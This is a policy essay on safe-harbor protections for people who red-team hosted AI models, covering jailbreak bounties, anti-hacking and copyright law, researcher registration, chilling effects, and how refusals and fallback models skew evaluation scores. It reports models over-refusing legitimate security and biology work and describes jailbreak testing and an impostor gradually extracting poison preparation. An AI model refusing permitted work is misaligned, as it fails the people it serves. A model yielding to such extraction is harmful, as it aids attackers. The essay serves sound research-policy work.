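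Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use work, and that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology capabilities. The first conclusion is convincing, but a trusted access programme wouldn't have revealed these scientists' intentions either. A credentials check would probably have confirmed that they were scientists. OpenAI tests whether research fits the institution's mission, and research at a military institute could easily pass that test.

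Even an honest scientist may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Someone in that position could pass every check and describe their purpose sincerely, and the developer would still be helping to build a weapon.

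With trusted access, Anthropic could have decided whether to support this kind of research at this institution, under whatever oversight existed there, instead of guessing at one scientist's motives. That approach requires judging institutions and governments, and it will sometimes exclude honest scientists because of where they work.

### People who study refusals and jailbreaks

None of these programmes is designed for someone who studies a model's safeguards. In the cybersecurity programmes, red-teaming means testing computer systems with permission, and biology access is for biological research. A researcher who measures refusals needs to test the ordinary version of the model without losing their account, because looser safeguards would change what they want to measure.

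Schemes that give researchers free or cheaper access don't solve this problem either. Through its AI for Science programme, Anthropic offers up to $50,000 in credits per project and screens applications for biosecurity risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered credits for outside research on AI safety, but credits do not by themselves authorise jailbreaks.

Bug bounties come closer, because they invite people to attack the safeguards. In areas such as biology, Anthropic accepts submissions of universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. In May 2025, it offered invited participants up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak against a new version of its classifiers. That August, OpenAI offered the same amount for a single prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer ten dangerous biology and chemistry questions. Google excluded jailbreaks from the AI bug bounty it launched in October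 2025 and asked people to report them through its products' feedback tools.

These terms are from 2025 and may have changed, but they show why a bounty is a poor substitute for independent research. Bounties reward successful attacks, so someone who finds that a model wrongly refuses toxicologists would earn nothing. OpenAI's bounty also required a non-disclosure agreement covering prompts, answers and findings, which would prevent a researcher from publishing the results.

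Safeguard research should be easier to authorise than penetration testing. To vet a penetration tester, an AI developer has to find out whether another company permitted the test. When the target is the developer's own model, the developer can give permission itself and record it on the researcher's account, so that a reviewer sees it before acting on a flag.

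## What safe-harbor policies promise researchers

A developer can also publish a general permission for anyone whose research meets stated conditions. A legal safe harbor is a promise not to take legal action over such research, and a technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend or restrict accounts because of it. A researcher needs both, because a developer that has promised not to sue can still close the account a study depends on.

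### The two proposals

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked AI developers to adopt both legal and technical safe harbors. The protection would cover research into any model behaviour that a developer's usage policy forbids. A typical security policy might protect someone who finds a way into other people's accounts, and this proposal would also protect someone who gets a model to write hate speech or explain a poison.

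Under the legal safe harbor, the developer would treat the research as authorised under US anti-hacking law and would not sue the researcher for bypassing technical protections. It would also waive the parts of its terms that forbid the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

Under the technical safe harbor, the developer would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. It could not restrict research for being against the company's interests. It would also offer independent review of research proposals, a transparent appeals process, and reinstatement for researchers it had wrongly penalised.

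The technical promise is weaker than the legal one. A company can easily decide never to sue a certain kind of researcher, but its automated systems will sometimes suspend one by mistake. A promise of "reasonable efforts" allows for these mistakes, so much of the protection against suspension has to come from the appeals process.

In return, researchers would test only permitted systems, avoid other people's private data and not disrupt the service. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

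### Seven developers in early 2024

Longpre and colleagues also compared seven developers' policies. The table covers the parts that matter most to a researcher who has been flagged.

| Developer | Legal protection for research | Reasons given for enforcement | Appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and "academic model safety research" | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research, at its own discretion | No | None found |
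| Meta | Security and privacy flaws, at its own discretion | No | None found |
| Cohere | No full safe harbor, but allowed stress testing if users reported harmful outputs | No | None found |
| Google | None beyond security research | Some | None found |
| Inflection | None | Some | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |

OpenAI added the words about model safety after reading an early draft of the paper, but the team thought it was still unclear which activities those words covered. Midjourney, by contrast, warned in its terms that if someone's knowing copyright infringement cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". A researcher studying whether an image model copies films could reasonably worry about that warning.

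Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide by themselves whether someone had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues thought this was the most important thing to change, because a company could withdraw safe-harbor protection from a researcher whose findings embarrassed it.

Researchers had a different kind of protection with Meta's Llama 2, because they could download the model and test it on their own computers, without an account that Meta could suspend. But a downloaded model lacks a hosted model's classifiers and account monitoring, so this doesn't help researchers who want to test those safeguards.

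Some of these policies have since changed. Anthropic, for example, now lets banned users appeal. But *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators.

### Where jailbreaks fall in newer policies

Under rules updated in May 2026, Anthropic's main bug bounty covers flaws in the company's infrastructure and code, but not jailbreaks or harmful outputs. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) also excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". In both documents, Anthropic invites people to email it about jailbreaks but doesn't promise that the testing behind those reports was allowed.

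Both documents contain a legal safe harbor for people who follow the rules, but Anthropic decides "in our sole determination" whether they made a good-faith effort. Anthropic doesn't promise in either document to keep a researcher's account open. The separate bounties for universal jailbreaks, described in the last section, have their own terms.

On its disclosure page, as of June 2026, OpenAI welcomes "hackers acting in good faith" but makes no promise there about lawsuits or accounts. The page links to the separate bug bounty rules. Jailbreaks are out of scope for OpenAI's public safety bounty too, although the company runs private campaigns on some kinds of harm. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks from its policy on assigning public reference numbers to security flaws and asks people to report them elsewhere.

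*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products. It found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) was in scope in 90% of cases, but jailbreaking was in scope in only 27%.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 reported AI incidents. Most involved harmful or misleading content, while the policies focused on technical flaws. Companies have a fair reason to exclude jailbreaks from bounties, since they could otherwise have to pay for thousands of slight variations. But a company can still promise not to punish people for findings it won't pay for.

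### Letting universities vouch for researchers

Under a technical safe harbor, someone has to decide which flagged accounts belong to researchers. A developer that decides alone can favour people it likes, so Longpre and colleagues proposed sharing the job with universities, nonprofits or government bodies. They suggested starting with NAIRR, a US programme that gives researchers access to computing power and AI tools.

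Each organisation would approve its own researchers and give them access keys that identify who sent a request. The developer could trace misuse to the organisation, which would be responsible for it. The University of Michigan had already acted as a go-between for research on Meta's social media data.

The paper also sketches how this could work alongside an appeals process:

1. Before testing, researchers register their names, institution, access key, subject and dates, and list any forbidden topics they plan to raise.
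2. When a monitor flags an account, the developer looks for a registration. If there is none, it can suspend the account.
3. If there is one, the developer checks whether it recognises the institution, whether the flagged requests match the plan, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules.
4. If the developer is still worried, it can suspend the account, but it then contacts the institution and explains why.
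5. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer and within a fixed time such as 30 days.

A registration, like the dated test plan in the section on appeals, predates the flag and gives the reviewer something specific to compare with the log.

The main weakness is that researchers without an institution still need someone to vouch for them. A nonprofit could do this, and the team named several that might join, including EleutherAI. But any organisation held responsible for misuse has a reason to reject strangers and risky projects. If the developer chooses the organisations, it can leave out its critics, so the team wanted NAIRR to help with the selection.

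Registration also lets the developer see which accounts are testing its model. The developer could then treat those accounts more leniently, even by accident, and the results would no longer reflect what ordinary users experience. A university could avoid this by holding the registration and confirming it only after the developer flags the account.

### US anti-hacking law

Researchers want a legal promise mainly because of two US laws. One is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which prohibits people from accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding their authorised access, and allows both criminal charges and private lawsuits. An AI developer could argue that someone who jailbreaks a model has exceeded their authorised access.

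The Supreme Court made that argument harder in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a police officer who was allowed to use a database did not break this law by using it for a forbidden purpose. A researcher who types forbidden questions into an ordinary chat window is in a somewhat similar position. But the case was about a database, and it doesn't settle whether getting past a model's safeguards counts as entering an off-limits area.

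A suspended researcher faces more legal risk. In 2016, a federal appeals court ruled against a company that had kept accessing Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. A researcher who opens a new account to finish a study after a ban could face the same argument. A technical safe harbor therefore also reduces legal risk, because it prevents the suspension that would make further testing look unauthorised.

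In 2022, the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must test solely to find or fix a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to improve security or safety.

This policy helps, but it binds only federal prosecutors, so state prosecutors can still bring charges and companies can still sue. It may also not cover research that isn't about security. Getting a model to help with a break-in seems like a security flaw, but a model refusing a medical question one day and answering it the next probably isn't one. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that the bug bounty company HackerOne asked the Justice Department to explain how the policy applies to AI. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said the policy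 "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

### US copyright law

Section 1201 of US copyright law forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Violators can face lawsuits, and a wilful violation for profit can be a crime. The Copyright Office reviews requests for exemptions every three years.

In 2023, a petitioner asked for an exemption from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act for research on bias in generative AI. Security research already had an exemption, but bias is not normally a security flaw. In October 2024, the Copyright Office recommended against the new exemption. It reasoned that researchers' main problems came from AI companies' control over their platforms, which an exemption would not change. It also doubted that common red-teaming techniques, such as writing jailbreak prompts, involved the kind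 of bypassing that section 1201 forbids.

That reading helps anyone who tests a model through its normal interface, but it isn't an exemption, and a court could disagree with it. Researchers also still need a technical safe harbor, because copyright law can't make a company restore an account. The next decision on exemptions is due in 2027.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) urged the US government to act without waiting for companies. They pointed out that Congress encouraged protection for security research but not for AI safety research.

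### The European code of practice

The European Union has gone further, at least formally. In July 2025 it published its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help developers comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

Developers of the most advanced models agree to give independent evaluators free access to the models after release, including versions with fewer safeguards. They also agree not to retaliate against evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the model, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

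These terms combine a legal and a technical safe harbor, but they protect only evaluators whom a developer has accepted under its own published criteria. They do not cover the example researcher, who uses an ordinary account and never applied.

Some national laws protect researchers who test a system without its owner's permission. Since 2023, Belgium has shielded security researchers who do this if they report flaws quickly and meet other conditions. That law is about computer security, so it would be a poor fit for a study of AI refusals.

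### HackerOne's framework, clause by clause

HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20, 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). It wrote a standard statement that any of these companies can adopt. The table summarises the main clauses of the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* and what each leaves open.

| Subject | What the company promises | What remains open |
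|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | To treat good-faith AI research on its own systems as authorised | Systems that belong to anyone else |
| Terms of service | To exempt the research, "on a limited basis", from rules that would interfere with it | Whether it must keep the account open |
| Legal action | Not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections | Lawsuits and charges by others |
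| Help in other disputes | To make the researcher's good faith known, if asked | Legal costs |
| Timing | To apply all this to research reported while the programme is active | Studies reported after it closes |

The definition of good faith is close to the Justice Department's but broader. It covers testing for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", and it omits the word "solely", so a researcher can presumably also be pursuing a degree or a publication. The researcher must still try to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and must use the results mainly to make the system or its users safer.

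IBM's (2025) safe harbor for security research also requires researchers to avoid harming IBM. A company could read that requirement to cover bad publicity, which an honest evaluation may well cause. HackerOne's wording avoids this problem by not mentioning harm to the company.

Under the statement, people may lose good-faith protection if they withhold findings until someone pays, damage systems unnecessarily, take sensitive data or copy a system to build a competing product. The last of these means the companies behind the distillation campaigns could not use this safe harbor. If a test is borderline, it is safer to ask the company first.

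In its guide for companies, HackerOne says an organisation should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and may not withdraw the protection retroactively. The two sides should try to agree on the question of good faith and, if they can't, look to best practices and standards. These are good rules, but they appear in the guide, not in the statement that companies adopt. Neither document names a person or body to settle a dispute.

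The statement also contains no direct promise about suspensions. A researcher could argue that a company can't ban someone for breaking a rule it has exempted them from. The company could reply that it only promised not to sue. It could settle the question by adding one sentence that promises to restore any account it suspends because of protected research.

Adopting the statement doesn't change what a company's programme covers. If the programme excludes jailbreaks, as Anthropic's does, a researcher could see the safe-harbor badge and still not know whether jailbreaking is allowed.

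There is little sign that leading AI developers have adopted the framework. HackerOne named no adopters at launch. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but the record of Anthropic's bounty rules from May 2026 leaves the AI safe harbor field empty. The record of its older disclosure programme (Anthropic, 2026), which Anthropic closed that month, shows HackerOne's safe harbor for ordinary security research but not the one for AI.

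### The researcher and the impostor

The example researcher from the first section fits HackerOne's definition fairly well. Inconsistent refusals are an "unintended outcome", and measuring them can make the model safer. The researcher gave a false professional reason in the fourth request, but the statement doesn't mention lying to a model, and Anthropic's bounty rules against deception concern its staff and contractors. The researcher should still describe the false reason in the plan, because a reviewer will otherwise see only a lie.

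The model partly answered the request about doses. A careful researcher would record this, store the text securely and not ask for the rest. They would also send the results to the developer, even if the model had behaved perfectly, because the statement protects only reported research.

The same study is out of scope from the first request under Anthropic's bounty rules. Under Longpre and colleagues' registration scheme, its status depends on the plan the researcher registered. If that plan covered only poisons, the fifth request, about computer intrusion, would look like a violation.

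Suppose the attacker also claims to be a researcher. The claim is plausible until the last two requests, when the attacker tries to find out how to prepare the poison. The attacker is also not registered and never reports anything.

A better-prepared attacker could write a test plan, add harmless subjects as cover, and report one jailbreak while withholding a better one. They would still fail HackerOne's definition of good-faith research, because they don't use the results mainly for safety, but the developer might never find out.

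### Which conditions a developer can check in time

A developer can check some safe-harbor conditions during the test, but several depend on what the person does later, which gives an attacker an advantage.

| Condition | During the work | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Registered the study in advance | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps to the stated subjects and dates | Mostly | Yes |
| Doesn't disrupt the service | Yes | Yes |
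| Takes no more harmful output than needed | Partly | Better, once the study is complete |
| Reports flaws promptly | No | Yes |
| Makes no threats or demands for money | Not until contact | Usually |
| Keeps details confidential | No | Only if a leak becomes public |
| Uses harmful output only for safety | No | Perhaps never |

Timing matters less for the legal safe harbor, because a company can wait months before deciding whether to sue, and by then it will know whether the person reported the flaw. For the technical safe harbor, it has to decide while the account is still active, before this most important piece of evidence exists.

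Limits on harmful output are also harder to apply to AI than to ordinary software. Anthropic tells security researchers not to exploit a flaw beyond what is "minimally required" to prove that it exists. One successful break-in usually proves a software flaw. But a researcher who wants to know how often a jailbreak works, to within 5 percentage points, needs about

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385

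attempts if the true rate is near one half. About 190 of them would then produce harmful answers. A rule that stops the researcher after the first success would make the measurement impossible. A better rule would limit what each answer can contain, for example by having the researcher cut answers short or use less dangerous subjects that trigger the same safeguards.

### Attackers who claim the protection

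Many developers will object that attackers would hide behind a technical safe harbor. Longpre and colleagues reply that anyone who breaks the rules loses the protection. That reply is convincing for lawsuits but less so for account suspensions, because an attacker who gets what they want in a week doesn't care about losing protection in three months.

Registration weakens the objection. After review, the imaginary service from earlier sections still suspected 720 attackers and 1,500 researchers and security workers. Suppose 40% of the researchers and security workers had registered a study, but only 1% of the attackers had managed to. The registered accounts would then include 600 honest people and about 7 attackers, so 1.2% would belong to attackers. If 10% of the attackers managed to register, that share would rise to about 11%.

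Both figures are far below the 83% needed to justify a ban in the earlier calculation, but well above the 0.1% needed to justify a temporary check. The developer should therefore leave registered accounts open and keep monitoring them. It can pause an account when the requests go beyond the registered subject or begin to form a usable procedure.

A technical safe harbor also need not loosen any safeguards, so classifiers can still block what they would block for anyone else. An attacker who is admitted by mistake benefits from more time and more attempts, but doesn't get the more permissive model that trusted access provides.

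Developers already have a simple way to recognise testers. Anthropic requires bug bounty participants to create accounts with a HackerOne email address and to attach their HackerOne user name to every request. A similar label could also work for studies of refusals, as long as the developer confirms that the user name matches the registration.

### Rights a developer cannot waive

A developer's safe-harbor policy binds only that developer. If a researcher tests a medical chatbot built on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's permission doesn't bind the company that runs the chatbot. HackerOne's statement explicitly includes the same limit.

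The bug bounty run by the code-hosting company GitHub partly protects researchers whose reports affect other companies. Before GitHub shares the substance of a report with another affected company, it tells the researcher and gets that company's commitment not to take legal action. It shares the researcher's identity only with written permission. An AI developer could do the same when a jailbreak also affects its business customers.

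A company's permission can remove the basis for a criminal charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because the offence depends on a lack of authorisation, but permission is irrelevant to other crimes.

Child sexual abuse material is the clearest case of testing that a developer can't authorise. Outside testers have a good reason to check whether an image model can produce it, because offenders will try. But producing or possessing such images is a serious crime in the United States and many other countries, and Longpre and colleagues warn that even asking a model for illegal content can be a crime, whatever the purpose. US law also requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse, so a company could not keep HackerOne's promise not to report the researcher.

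Only a government can remove the legal risk of testing whether a model can generate child sexual abuse material. Longpre and colleagues recommend clear official guidance and, where appropriate, legal protection for responsible testing. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting government-authorised AI developers and child-protection organisations run these tests. Without such legal authority, an independent researcher should not attempt them, even if the developer's safe harbor seems to cover them.

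### Reports that spread the attack

A published jailbreak can help attackers as well as developers, so security researchers usually give the company time to fix a flaw before describing it publicly. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest a delay of about 90 days.

Jailbreaks don't fit that timetable very well. A company can often fix a software bug completely, but a retrained classifier may still miss variations of the same jailbreak. The technique may also work on other companies' models, including downloaded ones that nobody can update. Thirty-four experts, including a writer for the security company Bugcrowd, proposed coordinated disclosure for AI flaws and standard protections for researchers. Coordination would let the person who finds a flaw warn several developers before publishing.

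The delay before publication needs a limit, or a company can use it to suppress criticism. Anthropic says in its bug bounty rules that it supports researchers' right to publish, but it also asks them to tell nobody about a flaw until it confirms in writing that they may, and it sets no deadline for doing so. Those rules cover flaws in its infrastructure, not jailbreaks. If Anthropic extended them to research on refusals, it would do better to copy the European code's limit of 30 business days, with exceptions for unusually dangerous findings.

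Researchers can also publish their results without the exact wording of their requests, and send that wording only to the developer. The example researcher could still report how often the model gave inconsistent answers and describe the kinds of request involved. An attacker would learn little from those results, so the developer would have little reason to delay their publication.

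## Whether enforcement discourages independent evaluation

Supporters of safe harbors argue that fear of bans and lawsuits leads researchers to drop, narrow, delay or withhold legitimate studies, or move them to a different model. There is good evidence that some researchers have this fear and that some have lost accounts, but the evidence about how many studies this has prevented is much weaker. Safeguards can also spoil a study whose author isn't afraid, by changing which model answers the questions.

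### What would count as evidence

The most convincing single case of enforcement discouraging evaluation would be a dated plan to test a hosted model, followed by a message in which the researcher abandons it because of the risk of a ban. Researchers rarely publish documents like these. If someone drops an idea after reading a company's terms, there is no record of it, and a researcher who has lost an account may keep quiet in the hope of getting it back. People also give up studies because they run out of money or lose interest, and they may find it more comfortable to say that they feared the company.

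Personal accounts can show that fear of enforcement stops some researchers from evaluating models, but not how common this is. A survey can estimate that if it includes researchers who dropped their studies. Suppose 1,000 researchers plan to study a hosted model's safeguards, 300 drop the study out of fear and 700 publish. A survey of published authors would miss all 300. It would be better to start from plans recorded before the studies began, such as grant applications or submissions to university ethics boards, and find out what happened to each one.

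To help show whether enforcement caused the change, researchers could count published studies of hosted models and of open models, which anyone can download, before and after a company tightened its rules. But if fear of enforcement led some researchers to switch from hosted models to open ones, this comparison would overstate the loss. Suppose each kind would have grown from 100 studies a year to 150, but 30 studies moved from hosted models to open ones. The counts would then be 120 and 180. An analyst who treated the open models as a measure of normal growth would conclude that hosted models had lost 60 studies, twice the true number, because each study that moved lowers one count and raises the other.

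### What researchers reported in 2024

The fullest collection of personal accounts comes from Longpre and colleagues, who summarised informal discussions among themselves and other AI evaluators. Many researchers waited for someone else to go first and then kept to the same limits. Some had a reason to choose safer subjects, such as mild prompt attacks instead of dangerous ones, or text instead of more provocative images. Others were unsure what they could publish and might share a finding only with close contacts.

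The team knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with the most at Midjourney. It withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check whether the companies had other reasons for the suspensions.

The paper describes one case, in which an artist found that Midjourney's image model reproduced copyrighted material, and Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds can quickly cost hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney's bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account. The case is good evidence that criticism can be expensive, but it isn't an example of a company preventing research, because the artist published the findings anyway.

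Longpre and colleagues don't say how many people took part in the discussions. They call the sample imperfect because it excludes people who were too afraid to do safety research at all, which would make the problem look smaller than it is. But people with a grievance were probably more likely to join, and the paper was arguing for safe harbors, so it could also make the problem look larger. Its themes are useful for choosing survey questions, but they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

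Hundreds of researchers, practitioners and advocates signed the open letter that Longpre and colleagues released with the paper. The signatures show that many people in the field took the concern seriously, but they are weak evidence of how much research was lost, since someone can sign without ever having dropped a study.

Fear of enforcement may also be greater than the actual risk. The team thought OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, yet many researchers still hesitated to attack its models. Their hesitation could be reasonable, because they need the same accounts for other work. Suppose a study has a 5% chance of causing a suspension, and each of 20 colleagues would then lose five working days. The expected loss is 20 × 5 × 0.05 = 5 working days. A year-long project can absorb that, but a student who wants to spend an afternoon checking a hunch probably shouldn't take the risk.

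### OpenAI's warnings about hidden reasoning

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, and showed users only a summary of that reasoning. eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Has Threatened to Ban Users Who Probe ChatGPT o1* (2024) summarises reporting by Benj Edwards of Ars Technica that OpenAI was emailing warnings to people who tried to find out more. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning*, OpenAI wrote in the email that further violations could lead to loss of access to the model.

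Marco Figueroa of Mozilla, who had been trying jailbreaks as a red-teamer, received OpenAI's warning email. 80 Level's *OpenAI Threatens People Who Try to Probe New ChatGPT Models* quotes his complaint that the work had put him "on the get banned list". Another user, Thebes, said she received the email after using the words "reasoning trace" in a prompt. If those words alone triggered the email, OpenAI was also warning people who were just curious about how the model worked.

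OpenAI had a commercial reason to protect the reasoning, because competitors could use it to train their own models. But safety researchers have a reason to read it, since it may reveal a plan that the final answer omits. The warnings show that good-faith research could attract a threat, and a threat can deter people who never receive one, though we can't tell from the warnings how many people stopped. Figueroa's public complaint gave OpenAI's critics an example to cite, which a researcher who quietly gave up would not have done.

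### An evaluation that did not take place

A data retention rule, much more than fear of a ban, led to the clearest recent case of a missing evaluation. When Claude Fable 5 launched, Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because doing so would have exposed its private questions. The foundation offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

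This is not a chilling effect as defined here, because the foundation was protecting its test rather than avoiding a penalty. The public still didn't get the result. Keeping records helps a developer investigate misuse, but a test loses much of its value if its recorded questions might end up in a model's training data.

The log4j ban, discussed in the section on reviewing flagged accounts, is closer to the usual idea of a chilling effect. OpenAI reversed the ban, but later reports suggest other people doing similar work were already looking for alternatives.

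### Moving to open models

Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reported in July that some cybersecurity researchers were switching to open models, including Chinese ones. In November 2026, Koebler reported that people who use AI for reverse engineering were also moving away from the big companies' models so they wouldn't have to worry about blocked requests or disabled accounts.

Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, gave a more specific example that month, after a break-in by an autonomous agent built with OpenAI's technology. According to *Use of Chinese AI to stop rogue OpenAI agent sparks concerns* (2026), the company analysed data from the attack with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, after leading US models declined to help. Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue then called for all defenders to have access to unrestricted models. The company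 has a commercial interest in open models, but its account of the refusals fits the high refusal rates for security work described earlier.

These are good examples of displacement, though mostly among people who use a model as a tool. A reverse engineer who switches to an open model can still take the television apart, but an evaluator who switches is no longer studying the original model.

Suppose a model gives harmful help on 20% of jailbreak attempts, and the company that hosts it runs a classifier that stops 90% of those answers. The hosted service then gives harmful help on 2% of attempts. A researcher who tested a downloaded copy would measure 20%, because the copy comes without the classifier. Most leading US models can't be downloaded, so the researcher would usually be testing a different model as well.

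In 2024, most of the red-teaming that Longpre and colleagues knew of used OpenAI's or Meta's Llama models. Researchers chose Llama partly to avoid suspensions, but also to examine a model's internal workings and to repeat tests on a version that wouldn't change, and hosted models rarely allow either. A count of papers about open models would therefore exaggerate the effect of enforcement unless it separated these reasons.

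### When safeguards change the results

Safeguards can also alter the results of researchers who keep testing hosted models, even if the provider takes no action against their accounts. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. Vals AI first scored the model with Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 taking over any task that Fable 5.1 refused, then recalculated the scores with those tasks counted as failures.

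| Test | With fallback | Fallback tasks counted as failures | Tasks with a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% | 23 of 267 |
| SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% | 195 of 262 |

The SRE Bench percentages imply that 60 tasks succeeded, 32 of them with help from a fallback model. Fable 5.1 therefore succeeded on 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, or about 42%. Based on the same run, a customer without fallback should expect a score of 11%, and a customer with fallback should expect 23%. The 42% score is the only one based entirely on Fable 5.1's own work, but the tasks that got past the classifiers may be unusually easy or hard.

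An overall score can obscure how much refusals affect results on individual tests. When Vals AI tested the original Fable 5, counting refusals as failures lowered the model's score on Vals AI's main index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved the model from second place to 94th.

The software used to run a model can affect its refusal rate as much as the choice of model does. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* describes 10,552 test runs on biology tasks. On one set of tasks, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time when run through a program called Pi and 16.8% through Anthropic's Claude Code. But with Opus 5, Claude Code had produced more refusals than Pi on all the tests outside biosecurity. Two careful evaluators could therefore publish very different refusal rates for the same model and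 the same questions.

Refusals can also leave too few answers to compare. On LatchBio's TxBench-PP, Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of 100 tasks. If five of those answers were correct, its accuracy on them would be 71%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 92%.

Results can also change over time. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that Fable 5 scored 54.8% on a software engineering test after Anthropic restored the model in July, about 10 points lower than in June. Mercor says the main change was the new cybersecurity classifier described earlier.

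Extra checks can lower a score even if the intended model answers everything, because the delays add up and an agent may run out of time.

An account's history can also affect tests that contain nothing sensitive. Vaughan reported in April that repeated cybersecurity flags in Codex could lead OpenAI to send all of an account's requests to a weaker model until the user got trusted access or the measure expired. A researcher who tested jailbreaks first might then unknowingly run a coding test on the weaker model. Running the sensitive test last would avoid this in the current project, but not in the next one.

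### If 8% of the questions fall back

Artificial Analysis (2026) turned fallback on when it tested Fable 5 and counted about 8% of its tasks falling back. If 80 questions fell back in another evaluator's 1,000-question test, that evaluator wouldn't know unless it checked which model had answered.

Assume the stronger model would get 75% of all the questions right, while the weaker one gets 45% of the 80 fallback questions right. The measured score is

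0.92 × 75% + 0.08 × 45% = 72.6%.

The error is the share of questions that fall back, multiplied by the difference between the two models on those questions:

0.08 × (75% − 45%) = 2.4 percentage points.

Even that small error would make a competing model with a score of 74% rank higher when it should rank lower. Repeating the test won't fix it, because the error goes in the same direction every time.

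The effect is much larger if the fallbacks are concentrated in one subject. Suppose the test includes 100 biology questions and all 80 fallbacks are among them. The measured biology score is 0.20 × 75% + 0.80 × 45% = 51%, although the stronger model could have scored 75%. Someone who used the 51% to judge whether the stronger model knows enough biology to be dangerous would badly underestimate its knowledge, but the 51% is the right figure for how much biology help the public can get.

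The 8% fallback rate depends on the test. Artificial Analysis found fallbacks on only 2% of tasks in GDPval-AA, its test of realistic office work, so evaluators can't use one test's rate to correct scores on another.

### What to record

The evaluator in this example could have found the problem by checking one field in the response. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, the guide to this feature of its Inspect software, explains that Inspect records both the requested model and the one that answered. Inspect also counts the fallbacks in each test item, including requests that Anthropic sent straight to the weaker model because of an earlier fallback.

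If a model refuses and no fallback model answers, Inspect by default usually scores the item zero, the same as a wrong answer. Evaluators can instead make each refusal stop the item with an error. If a fallback does answer, Inspect can't report why the first model refused, because Anthropic doesn't include the reason. To find out, evaluators have to run the item again without fallback, which may add more flags to the account.

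These records would catch most of the problems described above:

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Requested model and answering model, for every response | Fallbacks |
| Whether each item ended in an answer, a refusal or an error | Blocks that look like wrong answers |
| Start and end time of each request | Delays from extra checks |
| Account, access level and any earlier warnings | Stricter treatment because of past requests |
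| Test software and its version | Differences like the one LatchBio found |
| Answers to the same harmless questions at the start and end | A change of model or setting during the test |

With the first two records, the evaluator in the example could publish two other scores alongside the 72.6%. The score is 69.0% if fallbacks count as failures, and 75% on just the questions that the stronger model answered itself. The 75% matches the stronger model's true score only because the example assumes that the model would do equally well on the questions that triggered a fallback.

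None of this works if the developer hides the change, as Anthropic originally did with its restriction on AI-development work. An evaluator would then need access to an unrestricted version of the model for comparison.

### Critical research that continued

There are many critical studies of hosted models, which suggests that enforcement does not deter researchers very strongly. Longpre and colleagues themselves cite about 20 papers by outside researchers on attacks and other flaws in released models, even though the leading companies' terms forbade much of that work. In 2026, Okonkwo's and Weidener's teams published studies of how often models refuse biology requests.

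The 2026 studies mostly measured whether models refuse too much, which is less risky for researchers than trying to break the safeguards, so they are weaker evidence about whether enforcement discourages people who test jailbreaks. It is also impossible to tell from published papers how many other studies were dropped. If 50 studies appeared this year, 55 or 100 might have appeared without enforcement.

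Criticism can also change a company's policy, as it did when Anthropic reversed course on its hidden restriction. But many of the critics Goldman quoted were well known, and a student with the same complaint might have had less influence.

Companies have also offered the jailbreak bounties described earlier, which they would be unlikely to do if they wanted to stop all such research. But bounties can also displace research by drawing researchers away from questions they chose and toward questions a company pays for. Researchers may then cover fewer subjects even if they produce more studies.

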